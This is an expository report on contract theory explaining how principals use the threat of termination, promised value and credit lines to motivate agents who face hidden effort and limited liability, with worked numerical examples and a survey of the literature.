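# Firing agents after poor results: termination in dynamic moral hazard contracts

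## Hidden effort, noisy results and why pay alone is costly

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation between parties who want different things. The principal hands over a task and the agent carries it out. Examples include employer and worker, bank and borrower, and shareholders and chief executive. The principal usually cannot watch the agent closely enough to know how he behaves, but she can see the results and end the relationship if they are bad. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when that threat is worth making and how bad a record should be before she acts on it.

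Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, lay out the standard model. The agent chooses an action and bears its cost. The action leads to one of several outcomes, with probabilities that depend on the action. The principal sees only the outcome, so the contract specifies a payment for each one. In one of their examples, a brand hires a social media influencer to post about its products. A flat fee gives the influencer no reason to put effort into the post. A fee per view gives one, but views also depend on things the influencer doesn't control. A newer example is an AI agent that produces marketing content, whose provider might charge by results instead of by the token.

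Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot see the agent's conduct and the agent must give something up to act as the principal wants. Shirking means whatever the agent would rather do, such as taking it easy, diverting money or gambling with a loan. The outcome is a signal, meaning an observed result that depends on both the agent's conduct and chance. Most of the difficulty comes from chance. If effort always produced a good result and shirking always a bad one, the principal could solve the problem by compensating the agent for effort after a good result and paying nothing after a bad one.

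### One period of work

Suppose that effort costs the agent the equivalent of 1 in money. The result is bad with probability 0.1 if he works and 0.3 if he shirks. A good result is worth 10 to the principal and a bad one is worth nothing. The agent's outside option, which is what he gets if there is no relationship, is 0. Both sides care only about their average payoffs, not risk.

Effort is worth its cost of 1 here because it raises the chance of a good result from 0.7 to 0.9, which adds 2 to the principal's expected revenue. If she could see effort, she would pay 1 for it and keep 8 of the expected 9.

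She can't see it, so she offers a bonus *b* for a good result and nothing for a bad one. An agent who works gets 0.9*b* − 1 on average, and an agent who shirks gets 0.7*b*. Working is at least as good as shirking when

0.9*b* − 1 ≥ 0.7*b*, that is, *b* ≥ 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

The smallest bonus that induces effort is therefore 5, the cost of effort divided by the increase in the probability of success from working. The agent expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in pay and bears an effort cost of 1, which leaves him a rent of 3.5, the amount he gets beyond his outside option.

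An agent who shirks under the same contract expects 0.7 × 5, which is also 3.5. The two figures match because the smallest effective bonus makes the agent only just willing to work. (Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, because a slightly larger payment would make the agent prefer it too.) The rent arises because the agent can shirk and still collect the bonus seven times in ten, so the principal has to make working worth at least as much as shirking.

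A good result is rather weak evidence of effort. The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, defined here as how many times more probable a signal is under shirking than under effort. The ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a bad result and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for a good one. A ratio of 1 would mean no information, and the good result is close to that. The principal would much rather tie her incentives to the bad result. A fine of 5 after a bad result motivates the agent exactly as well as a bonus of 5 after a good one, and an agent who works would pay it only one time in ten.

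The principal cannot remove this rent because of limited liability, the rule that the agent cannot be made to pay her money. Without it, she could subtract 3.5 from both payments in the bonus contract, so that the agent would receive 1.5 after a good result and pay her 3.5 after a bad one. The gap between the two payments would still be 5, so he would still work, but his rent would be zero. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives this reason for why agents without limited liability earn no rent in the standard model, though its own, rather different model allows rent even without that protection.

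| Contract | After a good result | After a bad result | Agent's average gain | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive, agent shirks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Fines allowed, agent works | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 8 |
| No fines, agent works | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Limited liability describes most jobs fairly well. Workers rarely have the money to pay large fines, and the law often wouldn't let an employer collect them. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) gives the example of the minimum wage, which a worker receives however bad the results. The economist David Sappington analysed limited liability in 1983. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) restates his model in much the form used above, with both sides indifferent to risk and a principal who may not charge the agent.

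The bottom row of the table shows that the principal gets 4.5 when she pays for effort and 7 when she doesn't. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) treats this comparison as a separate step, first finding the cheapest contract that induces effort and then checking whether it beats paying nothing. In the example it doesn't, because effort would add only 2 to the principal's takings, while the bonus needed to induce it would cost her 4.5, even though the effort costs the agent only 1. For the bonus to pay for itself, good and bad results would have to differ in value by at least 22.5, so a bad result would have to cost her at least 12.5 instead of bringing in nothing.

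*Moral Hazard*, a University of Oslo course text, lists risk-sharing alongside rent as a possible cost of incentives, because an agent who dislikes risk wants extra pay for taking on a gamble. The example leaves out this second cost, but rent alone is enough to prevent the deal.

### What a second period changes

A principal who cannot fine the agent can still fire him. Firing requires no payment from the agent, so limited liability doesn't forbid it, but it hurts him because he loses the rent that made the job worth having.

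Suppose the same job runs for two periods and the principal wants effort in both. Both sides value a unit of money next period at 0.95 of a unit now (the discount factor). The principal could treat the periods separately and offer a bonus of 5 in each, which would give the agent a total rent of 3.5 + 0.95 × 3.5 = 6.825.

Or she could let him stay for the second period only if the first goes well. The second period still needs a bonus of 5 because nothing comes after it, so having the job then is worth 3.5 to him, or 0.95 × 3.5 = 3.325 when valued in the first period. A good first result must be worth 5 more to him than a bad one. The prospect of staying provides 3.325 of that, so the first-period bonus only needs to be 1.675.

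His rent over both periods is now 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, about half of what it was. The second-period rent, which the principal had to leave him anyway, now also motivates him in the first period. But an agent who works still loses his job one time in ten because of bad luck in the first period. If the principal has nobody else to hire, she also loses the 4.5 she would have made from him in the second period.

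Stiglitz and Weiss (1983), in *Incentive effects of terminations*, developed this argument for credit and labor markets. Crawford (1987), in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory*, gives a careful account of the credit version, in which a bank and a borrower deal with each other twice. The borrower takes a loan and picks a project whose risk the bank cannot see. Before deciding on a second loan, the bank sees whether the borrower defaults. Riskier projects lead to default more often, so a default is a signal about the choice of project, just as a bad result is a signal about effort.

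*Macro-Economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing*, a later paper by Stiglitz and Weiss (1987), gives a simple account of why a borrower might choose a riskier project. A risky technique succeeds less often than a safe one and earns less on average, but earns more when it succeeds. The borrower keeps what is left after repayment if the project succeeds and loses only his collateral if it fails, so the bank bears part of the loss. Raising the interest rate makes the risky technique more tempting because it reduces the safe technique's modest profit by a larger proportion.

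The bank therefore uses something other than price. In some of the market equilibria that Stiglitz and Weiss found, borrowers who repay a high-interest first loan get a low rate on the second, while borrowers who default get a worse rate or no second loan. Like the 3.5 in the example, the low-rate second loan is something a borrower would be sorry to lose, so he chooses a safer first project to protect it. Crawford notes, however, that the model may also have equilibria in which some lenders do not punish a first default.

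The argument depends on commitment, the principal's ability to carry out the contract later even when both sides would then prefer to change it. After a default the first project is over, so cutting off the borrower can't improve it, and bank and borrower might both gain from another loan. Stiglitz and Weiss assume that a lender carries out the threat to protect its reputation. Crawford objects that they let the lender commit to refusing credit but not to keeping the second-period interest rate unchanged, and don't explain why reputation would enforce only the first promise. Crawford also points out that a borrower who defaults through bad luck may lose the credit he would need to recover, while others with clearly worse projects go on borrowing.

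### Firing to motivate and firing to select

All the borrowers in the 1983 model are identical, so a bank learns nothing about a borrower's type when he defaults, and the next applicant will be no better. Cutting off defaulters helps the bank only because the threat of losing credit affects how borrowers behave beforehand.

Most talk about firing concerns finding better workers rather than motivating current ones. An employer who isn't sure whether someone is any good watches the results, concludes that he isn't, and looks for someone better. The benefit comes from the replacement, and it would exist even if the threat of dismissal had never changed anyone's behavior. Grochulski and Zhang (2021) make the same distinction in *Termination as an Incentive Device*. Their model isolates moral hazard, and they acknowledge that real firms also dismiss people after learning their type. A single dismissal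 can serve both purposes, but the two require different calculations, so this report covers the theory of firing to motivate first and judging ability afterward.

The threat of firing motivates an agent only if he has something to lose. Grochulski and Zhang call this "skin in the game" and measure it as what the agent expects from staying minus his outside option. In the two-period example, the agent's stake in the second period is 3.5. If he could take another job worth 3.5 the day after being fired, he would lose nothing, so the threat would not motivate him and the first-period bonus would go back up to 5. A borrower may be in that position even without finding a new lender. *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting* describes credit markets with weak creditor protection, where a borrower can keep the money already lent and invest it, and so has little need of another loan.

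An employer can also give the worker something to lose by paying more. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argued that firms for which shirking is especially costly will pay higher wages than other firms, even to identical workers. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, call the underlying arrangement a termination contract, in which the worker receives an agreed wage as long as performance is satisfactory and is dismissed when it is not. They show that such informal agreements can be sustained only if the two sides are jointly better off continuing the relationship than ending it. The firm in their model cannot prove performance in court but observes it without error, so a worker who performs as agreed does not face the risk of dismissal through bad luck that noisy results create.

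### A job with no last period

Two periods are not enough to sustain effort in the running example. Inducing effort in the last period still requires the full bonus of 5, and a principal who is free to choose would still rather pay nothing and accept shirking. This changes if the job has no fixed end.

Suppose the principal pays 1.675 after every good result, fires the agent at the first bad one, and can hire an identical replacement at no cost. The job is then worth 3.5 to the agent at the start of any period. After a good result, the agent gets 1.675 and keeps a job worth 3.325 in today's money, for a total of 5. Working produces a good result with probability 0.9 and has an effort cost of 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Shirking produces a good result with probability 0.7, so it is also worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The agent is therefore willing to work in every period, and the principal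 makes 9 − 0.9 × 1.675, or about 7.49 per period. This is more than the 7 she gets from an agent who shirks, so the threat of dismissal makes effort worth paying for, which it was not with bonuses alone.

If nobody can replace a fired agent, firing at the first bad result is worse for the principal than paying no bonus and keeping a shirker forever. An agent who always works lasts ten periods on average under this rule, and the principal gets nothing after that. Her discounted total is about 52, compared with 140 from keeping the shirker. She needs a more patient rule, under which good results earn the agent some protection against a later bad one. She then fires him only when the value he can still expect from the relationship falls to a set level, the firing threshold.

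## Promised value: how a whole record becomes one number

To run such a rule, the principal has to keep track of the agent's promised value, which is what the agent can still expect to gain from the contract after a given record. It equals all future pay minus the cost of all future effort, averaged over chance and discounted to the present. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) calls it the "continuation value", and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) calls it "promised continuation utility".

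When the principal fired the agent at the first bad result, the promised value took only two levels, 3.5 while the agent had the job and 0 after he lost it. Under a contract that allows more bad results before firing, the promised value also takes levels between 0 and 3.5 and levels above 3.5.

### Why one number is enough

A contract could make pay and dismissal depend on everything that has happened so far. With two possible results per period, twenty periods can produce just over a million different records, and the principal could treat each one differently. Economists knew by the mid-1980s that the best contract does depend on the history of results, which made a relationship with no end date look hopeless to analyze.

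In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, Spear and Srivastava (1987) showed that the principal can write the optimal contract as a single rule that stays the same in every period, and that the only information she needs from the past is the agent's promised value.

Under an optimal contract, if two records leave the agent with the same promised value, the principal's profit from then on is also the same. Suppose instead that two records both leave him with a promised value of 8, but the contract continues differently after each, and one continuation earns the principal more. She could use that continuation after both records. The agent's earlier choices would stay the same, because they depended on how much each record would be worth to him, and both are still worth 8. The continuation would also motivate him just as well after either record, because its incentives don't depend on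 how he got there. The principal would earn more, so the original contract can't have been optimal.

Lambert's slides on the paper, also titled *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, describe the solution as four functions of the promised value: the effort to ask for, the pay after each result, the promised value to carry into the next period after each result, and the principal's expected profit. Once the principal sees the result, she uses the current promised value to set the pay and the next promised value. If better results are always stronger evidence of effort, both rise with the result.

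Renner and Schmedders (2020), in *Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models*, prove the theorem again with more modern methods, but they reject the 1987 paper's claim that the principal's profit never rises with the promised value. She must deliver exactly the value she has promised, and a very low promise can leave her with so little effort from the agent that she would earn more if she owed him slightly more. The 1987 paper also claims that her profit function is concave, meaning that it never bends upward. Renner and Schmedders show that the proof is insufficient and suspect that the claim is false, though they found no counterexample. Neither problem affects the main result.

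Hidden savings can invalidate the swap, which works only if two agents with the same promised value respond in the same way to the same continuation. An agent with secret savings may not respond like one without them. Renner and Schmedders explain that the principal would then need a separate promised value and a separate incentive condition for each possible hidden state. If the agent's savings could be any amount, the principal would need infinitely many of each.

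### The two constraints

Let *W* be the agent's promised value at the start of a period. After a good result he receives pay *p*<sub>G</sub> and carries a promised value of *W*<sub>G</sub> into the next period; after a bad one he gets *p*<sub>B</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub>. For an agent who works in the running example,

*W* = 0.9(*p*<sub>G</sub> + 0.95*W*<sub>G</sub>) + 0.1(*p*<sub>B</sub> + 0.95*W*<sub>B</sub>) − 1.

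The promise-keeping constraint requires today's promised value to equal the agent's expected pay today, minus the cost of effort, plus the discounted expected value tomorrow. It prevents the principal from promising a value that the rest of the contract doesn't deliver.

The incentive constraint makes working at least as good as shirking. It is the condition for the one-period bonus again, except that promises now count alongside pay:

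(*p*<sub>G</sub> + 0.95*W*<sub>G</sub>) − (*p*<sub>B</sub> + 0.95*W*<sub>B</sub>) ≥ 1/0.2 = 5.

The principal can now provide the 5 in cash, promises or a mixture of the two, as she did when she fired at the first bad result.

If pay is the same whatever the result, the promises have to provide all of the incentive:

*W*<sub>G</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 1/(0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 5.26.

In general, the required gap is the cost of effort divided by the product of the discount factor and the difference in probabilities. Here the gap is slightly more than 5 because the agent waits a period for it. Less informative results require a much larger gap. If shirking raised the probability of a bad result from 0.1 to only 0.2, the gap would be about 10.5.

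The principal has no reason to make the gap wider than this when the agent's only choice is whether to work. A wider gap would not increase the agent's effort, and it would lower his promised value faster after bad luck, bringing termination closer.

### Following a record

Suppose the agent starts with a promised value of 10 and the principal isn't paying him yet. Promise keeping then requires an expected value next period of (10 + 1)/0.95, or about 11.58. The promised value has to grow on average because the agent bears the cost of effort today and waits for his reward. For the two possible values to be 5.26 apart, a good result must raise the promised value to about 12.1 and a bad one must lower it to about 6.8.

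The same calculation works at other levels, as long as the values it gives are ones the contract can deliver:

*W*<sub>G</sub> = (*W* + 1.5)/0.95 and *W*<sub>B</sub> = (*W* − 3.5)/0.95.

A good result adds 1.5 to the balance and a bad one takes off 3.5. Dividing by 0.95 then adds a period's interest. (The 3.5 is the rent from the one-period job. It is what the agent expects to gain by working, compared with being sure of a bad result at no cost.)

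| Results so far | Promised value |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Bad | 6.8 |
| Bad, bad | 3.5 |
| Bad, bad, bad | 0.02 |
| Good | 12.1 |
| Good, bad | 9.1 |
| Bad, good | 8.8 |
| Four good | 19.1 |
| Four good, then three bad | 10.6 |
| Four good, then six bad | 0.8 |

Three bad results at the start bring the agent's promised value close to zero, and the contract can't take much more from him because he is free to quit. If the same three bad results come after four good ones, his promised value ends slightly above where it started. After those four good results, it takes six bad ones in a row to bring it close to zero.

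The agent's past successes help protect him from being fired because the principal still owes him for them. When the first good result raised his promised value from 10 to 12.1, she gave him a larger claim on future pay instead of cash. That claim is valuable partly because it lets him survive more bad luck before he is fired. If she later ignored the good result, she would be taking back pay he had earned.

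The successes put him further from dismissal without changing his incentive to work. A bad result still leaves him 5.26 worse off than a good one, whether his promised value is 19.1 or 10.

Under a strike count, the penalty for a bad result grows with each strike. Suppose the principal pays a flat wage and fires the agent at his third bad result, however many good ones he has had. The agent loses the least from the first strike, because he still has two left, and loses the whole job at the third. For him to lose the required 5.26 at the first strike, the wage would have to be about 2.78 per period. He would then lose about 8.0 at the second and about 12.3 at the third, more than twice what it takes to make him work. Promised value can keep the penalty at the required size throughout because it also changes after good results.

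The order of results also matters. A good result followed by a bad one leaves the agent with 9.1, while a bad one followed by a good one leaves him with 8.8, because the earlier result has earned interest for longer. In this example, the effect of an old result grows while pay is on hold, whereas many employers give more weight to recent performance.

The promised value stops growing at 70. At that level, a bad result takes off 3.5 and interest restores it, since 66.5/0.95 = 70. This is also the value of receiving the one-period rent of 3.5 in every period forever. The agent no longer needs protection from being fired, and the principal can pay him a cash bonus of 5 for each good result. *Dynamic Security Design* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar arrangement for an entrepreneur who could secretly divert a firm's cash. The firm builds up reserves and pays dividends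 once its retained earnings reach a threshold, so its cash balance plays much the same role as the promised value.

In unemployment insurance, the bad result is another period without a job. The insurer can't see how hard a jobless person is looking for work, only whether he has found any. Renner and Schmedders solve Hopenhayn and Nicolini's model of this problem and find that benefits should fall the longer someone is out of work. Each further period without a job lowers his promised value, and the benefit falls with it. If he can leave the scheme whenever it offers him too little, the benefit may level off for a while.

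### Results that arrive continuously

The example's rule can be put in one line. Count a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0, and suppose again that pay doesn't depend on the current result. Then

next *W* = (*W* − pay + 1)/0.95 + 5.26 × (result − 0.9).

The first part is what the agent is owed, brought forward one period. The second is 5.26 times the surprise, which is the result minus what an agent who works would produce on average. The surprise averages zero if the agent works.

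Sannikov's law of motion has the same two parts, for a job in which results arrive all the time. Total output *X* changes over a short interval d*t* by

d*X* = *A* d*t* + *σ* d*Z*,

where *A* is the agent's effort, *Z* is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk that is as likely to go up as down) and *σ* is the amount of noise. The agent's pay is *C*, which gives him a benefit of *u*(*C*), and his effort costs him *h*(*A*). Both sides discount the future at rate *r*. The promised value then moves according to

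d*W* = *r*(*W* − *u*(*C*) + *h*(*A*)) d*t* + *rY*(d*X* − *A* d*t*).

The term *rW* d*t* is interest on what the principal owes the agent. Paying the agent reduces this debt, so *u*(*C*) has a minus sign, while his effort increases it, so *h*(*A*) has a plus sign. The last term depends on the surprise, which is actual output minus what the agreed effort would produce on average, and *Y* is the sensitivity of the promised value to that surprise.

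The extra factors of *r* come from the units. Sannikov measures *W* as an average rate of benefit, so a constant income of *c* for life with no work has value *u*(*c*). The running example uses totals instead.

The law follows from how the agent's expected lifetime total behaves. This total is everything he has received so far, net of his effort, plus everything he expects from now on, all discounted to the start. If he works as agreed, nobody can expect the total to rise or fall, because any change he could foresee would already be in it. It changes only with news, and the only news in the model is an output surprise, meaning the difference between actual output and what the agreed effort would produce on average. Sannikov uses a theorem about Brownian motion to show that every change in the total must be some multiple of the output surprise, and *Y* is that multiple, rescaled.

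*Y* also determines how hard the agent works. Effort *a* raises average output by *a*, which increases his promised value by *Ya*, but costs him *h*(*a*). He therefore chooses the effort that maximizes *Ya* − *h*(*a*). If he can only work at level *a* or not at all, *Y* must be at least *h*(*a*)/*a* to make him work. If effort can vary smoothly, *Y* must equal the marginal cost of effort, which is the extra cost per unit of extra effort. Sannikov proves that a contract that meets this condition at every moment also deters more elaborate plans, such as shirking for a year and then working hard.

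In one of Sannikov's numerical examples, the cost of effort is 0.5*a*² + 0.4*a*, so the marginal cost is *a* + 0.4. An effort of 0.5 therefore requires a *Y* of 0.9, and an effort of 1 requires a *Y* of 1.4. The principal chooses the smallest *Y* that works, because this agent dislikes risk and she has to compensate him for bearing it.

The principal can't motivate the agent without exposing him to some risk. She sees only the combined effect of his effort and luck on output, so any sensitivity large enough to make him work also makes his promised value respond to luck. Even when he works exactly as agreed, the output surprise is pure noise, *σ* d*Z*, and his promised value moves by *rYσ* d*Z*. In Sannikov's model the required *Y* doesn't depend on *σ*, so doubling the noise doubles the random movement in his promised value without making him work any harder. In the running example, the promised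 value of an agent who works in every period moves around its expected path by about 1.6 per period (one standard deviation).

The promised value depends on the output record and the contract from that point on, so the principal can calculate it without knowing what the agent did. Two agents with the same record have the same promised value, even if one worked throughout and the other shirked and was lucky.

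Sannikov's approach made these contracts much easier to study, because the principal's best policy comes from solving a single differential equation in *W*. Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, re-examined the mathematics and found important gaps. They accept the reduction to promised value, which later work has justified rigorously. They mainly disagree with Sannikov about the top of the range, where his principal retires a successful agent on a generous income because the agent has become too expensive to motivate. They show that this happens only under particular conditions on the agent's preferences and cost of effort.

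Renner and Schmedders warn that results from continuous time don't automatically carry over to discrete time. Biais and colleagues connected the two for the entrepreneur with limited liability by solving the contract first in discrete time and then in the continuous limit.

### Why promised value isn't reputation

The agent's promised value rises with success and falls with failure, but it does not rate his ability, because the pure model covers only firing to motivate and the principal has nothing to learn about his ability. She knows that the contract makes it worth his while to work, so after a bad result she still believes that he worked and was unlucky. His chance of a good result next time is 0.9 whether his promised value is 19 or 4.

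The principal lowers the agent's promised value even when a bad result is just bad luck, because she committed to doing so. If the agent expected her to excuse bad luck, he would have no reason to work, and some bad results would then come from his lack of effort.

Reputation is a belief about what someone is like. Holmstrom (1999) studied managers who work hard because employers are still judging their ability from their results. As the record gets longer, each new result usually changes that belief less, so a failure matters less after twenty years than after one. By contrast, a failure lowers the promised value of the agent in the running example by as much in his twentieth year as in his first, as long as his incentives still come from promises. A good reputation may also get a manager hired elsewhere, but a promised value is a claim on one principal, and other employers have no reason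 to honor it.

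## When the promised value runs out: the firing threshold

Every bad result lowers the agent's promised value by the same amount, so enough of them close together will leave him with too little to lose for the principal to motivate him. The firing threshold is the promised value below which this happens.

After a bad result, the agent's pay and remaining promises must together be worth at least zero, because limited liability stops the principal from charging him and he is free to leave. After a good result, they must be worth at least 5 more than after a bad one, or he won't work. An agent who works can therefore expect at least 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. If the principal owes him less than that, she can't give him exactly what she owes and also make him work.

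The threshold for effort is thus the rent from the one-period job. In general it equals

cost of effort × chance of a good result when shirking ÷ difference in probabilities = 1 × 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

Noisier results raise the firing threshold. If shirking only doubled the probability of a bad result, from 0.1 to 0.2, the principal could no longer get effort from an agent with a promised value below 8.

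### Between zero and 3.5

If an agent is hired with a promised value of 3.5, a bad result in his first period takes it to (3.5 − 3.5)/0.95 = 0, and the principal fires him. If the first result is good and she defers his pay, his promised value rises to 5.26. A bad result in the second period then lowers it to 1.86, which is above zero but too low to make him work.

After a bad result in the second period, she has to leave him with 1.86 on average. To do that while still getting some work out of him, she draws lots. With probability 1.86/3.5, or 53 percent, she keeps him and restores his promised value to 3.5. Otherwise she fires him. If he expected her always to restore it to 3.5, he would shirk in the second period, because a good result would leave him at 7.12, only 3.62 more than a bad one, and the required gap is 5.26.

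The same calculation applies to two of the records in the earlier table, where the promised value began at 10. Three bad results at the start leave 0.02, so the agent has about half a percent chance of staying. Four good results followed by six bad ones leave 0.77, so he has a 22 percent chance.

| Promised value | What the principal does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ends the relationship |
| Between 0 and 3.5 | Draws lots between firing and a return to 3.5 |
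| From 3.5 up to 70 | Asks for effort and holds back pay |
| 70 | Asks for effort, pays 5 for each good result, never fires |

Few employers fire people by lottery, and the lottery is partly an artifact of results that come in lumps. Biais and colleagues offer another reading of it, in which the investors shrink the firm instead of gambling on its closure. An agent with a promised value of 1.86 would keep 53 percent of his job for certain. (A spell without work could also rebuild his promised value, as a later section explains.)

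The incentive argument requires only that the agent's value fall to zero. The principal can achieve this by firing him or by keeping him on at no pay and letting him shirk, since both are worth nothing to him. With the payoffs used so far, a shirker still brings her 7 a period, so she does better to fire him only if she has a better use for the post. A free replacement would be enough, because she makes about 7.49 a period under the simple rule of firing at the first bad result. She would also do better to fire him if shirking did real damage. If a bad result cost her 25 instead of bringing in nothing, an agent who works would earn her 6.5 a period on average and one who shirks would lose her 0.5.

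### The level at which the threat lapses

The other end of the range is 70 (3.5/0.05), the level at which interest makes up for every bad result and the agent is safe from being fired.

An agent hired at a promised value of 3.5 needs 22 good results in a row to reach 70, and an agent who works has about a one-in-ten chance of producing them from the start. The principal holds back all his pay until he reaches 70. Both sides value next period at 0.95 of this one, so she loses nothing by deferring pay, and each unit she defers makes it less likely that she will have to fire an agent she would like to keep. In the long run he either loses his job or reaches 70 and keeps it for good.

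This depends on the two sides being equally patient. Most agents who need a principal's money are less patient than she is, so she has to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

### DeMarzo and Sannikov's firm

The standard treatment of that problem dates from 2006. DeMarzo and Sannikov, in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, consider an agent who runs a project with other people's money. Over a short interval the project produces cash of

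d*Y* = *μ* d*t* + *σ* d*Z*,

where *μ* is the average cash flow, *σ* is the amount of noise and *Z* is again a Brownian motion. The agent sees the cash, and the investors see only what he reports. If he hides a dollar, he gets to enjoy a fraction *λ* of it, and concealment uses up the rest. Neither side minds risk. The investors discount the future at rate *r* and the agent at a higher rate *γ*. If the relationship ends, he gets his outside option *R* and they get the liquidation value *L*.

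The agent also has little money of his own. If he were rich, he could buy the project outright and run it forever, with no investor to steal from.

His promised value follows the law of motion from the previous section, in slightly different notation:

d*W* = *γW* d*t* − d*I* + *λ*(d*Ŷ* − *μ* d*t*).

Here d*I* is his pay and d*Ŷ* is the cash he reports. If he hides a dollar, he gains *λ* now but loses whatever reporting it would have added to his promised value. He therefore reports honestly as long as a reported dollar adds at least *λ* to that value. As in the running example, the investors have no reason to set the multiplier on the surprise any higher, so it equals *λ*.

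The same contract works when the problem is laziness instead of theft. If slacking off gives the agent a private benefit worth 8 and lowers average cash flow by 10, then *λ* is 0.8.

Investors terminate the contract as soon as the agent's promised value, *W*, falls to *R*, the value of his outside option. They can't push *W* below *R*, because he could always steal enough before termination to match his outside option. They also can't hold *W* at *R* and keep the project going. To deter stealing, they must give him a stake in every reported dollar, and because results arrive continuously, the noise in those dollars would immediately take *W* below *R*.

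In the running example, the threshold for effort was 3.5 above the outside option, because a whole period's result arrives at once and the promised value needs room to fall by the full penalty. When results arrive continuously, each penalty is tiny and the threshold falls to the outside option. The lottery is also no longer needed, because the promised value cannot jump from a level that supports effort to one that is too low. DeMarzo and Sannikov, who call randomizing over termination "somewhat unnatural", count this among the advantages of their setting.

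### Where pay begins

Let *b*(*W*) be the most the investors can expect to make while owing the agent *W*. While they are not paying him, it satisfies

*rb* = *μ* + *γWb*′ + ½*λ*²*σ*²*b*″.

The left side is the return investors require on the value of their claim. The right side adds up the three sources of that return. The first is the project's average yield, *μ*. The second comes from the agent's promised value, which grows at rate *γ*, and *b*′ measures how much that growth helps or hurts investors. The third is the loss from noise. It is negative because *b* is concave, so bad luck near the threshold lowers the value of the investors' claim by more than equally large good luck raises it.

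The solution needs three more conditions. The first is *b*(*R*) = *L*, because the investors liquidate at the threshold *R* and receive the liquidation value *L*.

The other two locate *W*<sub>pay</sub>, the level at which the agent starts to receive cash. Investors can always reduce what they owe by a dollar by paying him a dollar, so owing him one more dollar never costs them more than that. They begin to pay when it costs exactly that much:

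*b*′(*W*<sub>pay</sub>) = −1.

And they choose the level so that

*rb*(*W*<sub>pay</sub>) + *γW*<sub>pay</sub> = *μ*.

This last condition weighs the risk of termination against the agent's impatience. Raising *W*<sub>pay</sub> puts the agent further from termination but delays his pay, and he requires a return of *γ* for waiting, while the investors require only *r* on their own money. The investors should keep deferring his pay until the returns that both sides require equal the project's average cash flow.

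The working-paper version, *A Continuous-Time Agency Model of Optimal Contracting and Capital Structure* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2004), illustrates this with a numerical example. Cash flow averages 10 per period with a standard deviation of 20. The market interest rate is 10 percent and the agent's discount rate is 15 percent. Diverting money wastes 20 percent of it, so *λ* is 0.8. The project would be worth 100 if it ran forever under an honest agent, and its assets would fetch 65 in liquidation.

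With an outside option of zero, which their figures imply, pay begins at a promised value of 48. The investors' claim is then worth 28, which satisfies the condition because 10 percent of 28 (2.8) plus 15 percent of 48 (7.2) equals 10. The two claims add up to 76, which is 24 less than the 100 that an honest agent would produce. This value is lost because the investors cannot see the cash, so the agent is paid later than he would like and the project may have to close.

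### The credit line as a firing rule

DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the firm can use ordinary securities to track the agent's promised value, so nobody has to calculate it. In the example, the firm has long-term debt of 10 at 10 percent interest, a credit line of up to 60 at 15 percent, and shares, of which the agent holds 80 percent and outsiders the rest. The firm draws on the credit line to cover losses and uses profits to pay it down. Once the line is paid off, the firm pays dividends. If it overdraws the line, it defaults and the project ends.

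The unused part of the line tracks the agent's promised value. If the credit limit is *C* and the firm has drawn *M*, then

*W* = *R* + *λ*(*C* − *M*),

which here is 0.8 × (60 − *M*). A firm that owes nothing on its line has an agent with a promised value of 48, and one that owes 50 has an agent with 8 left. Each dollar of loss uses up a dollar of credit and 80 cents of the agent's future.

The agent gains nothing by drawing all his remaining credit, paying it out as a dividend and letting the firm default. His 80 percent share of that dividend is 0.8 × (60 − *M*), exactly what he can expect by staying. His shares are worthless in liquidation, so he can't profit from that either. Stealing is no better, because he gets 80 cents of each dollar whether he steals it or pays it out as a dividend.

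The long-term debt has to be the right size for this to hold. Interest is 1 per period on the debt and 9 on a fully drawn credit line, so the two payments just use up the average cash flow of 10. With more debt, the agent would be so far behind that he would do better to draw the rest of the credit line and leave. With less debt, he would keep saving cash for further protection after paying off the line, although the investors want him to pay dividends. A very volatile project may need such a large credit line that the required debt is negative, meaning the firm has to keep a cash deposit with its lender.

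In the sample path that DeMarzo and Sannikov plot, the firm exhausts its credit line after 2.7 periods, and the creditors recover 65 of the 70 they are owed. Past losses don't affect future cash flows, so the project would still be worth 100 under an honest agent, but the agent no longer has a reason to be honest.

Secret savings don't invalidate the promised-value method here, though they can in general. A diverted dollar is worth the same 80 cents to the agent whenever he takes it, and money in his private account grows more slowly than he discounts the future, so he has no reason to save it. The discrete-time model of Biais and colleagues leads to the same contract as its periods shrink, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the mathematics of Brownian motion. They also find that when periods are short enough, an entrepreneur with little wealth would get no funding under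 a one-period version of the contract, even for a project that needs no initial investment.

DeMarzo and Sannikov report that credit lines accounted for 63 percent of all corporate debt by dollar volume between 1995 and 2004, though firms have many reasons to want credit lines besides keeping managers honest.

### How much bad luck the contract allows

An agent can build up at most *W*<sub>pay</sub> − *R* of protection against being fired, and the credit limit is that amount divided by *λ*. DeMarzo and Sannikov show how the credit limit depends on the rest of the contract.

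A higher liquidation value shortens the line. When closing the project wastes less, the investors have less reason to pay for slack. The size of the effect is

∂*W*<sub>pay</sub>/∂*L* = −*r*/(*γ* − *r*) × (the present value of a dollar paid at termination),

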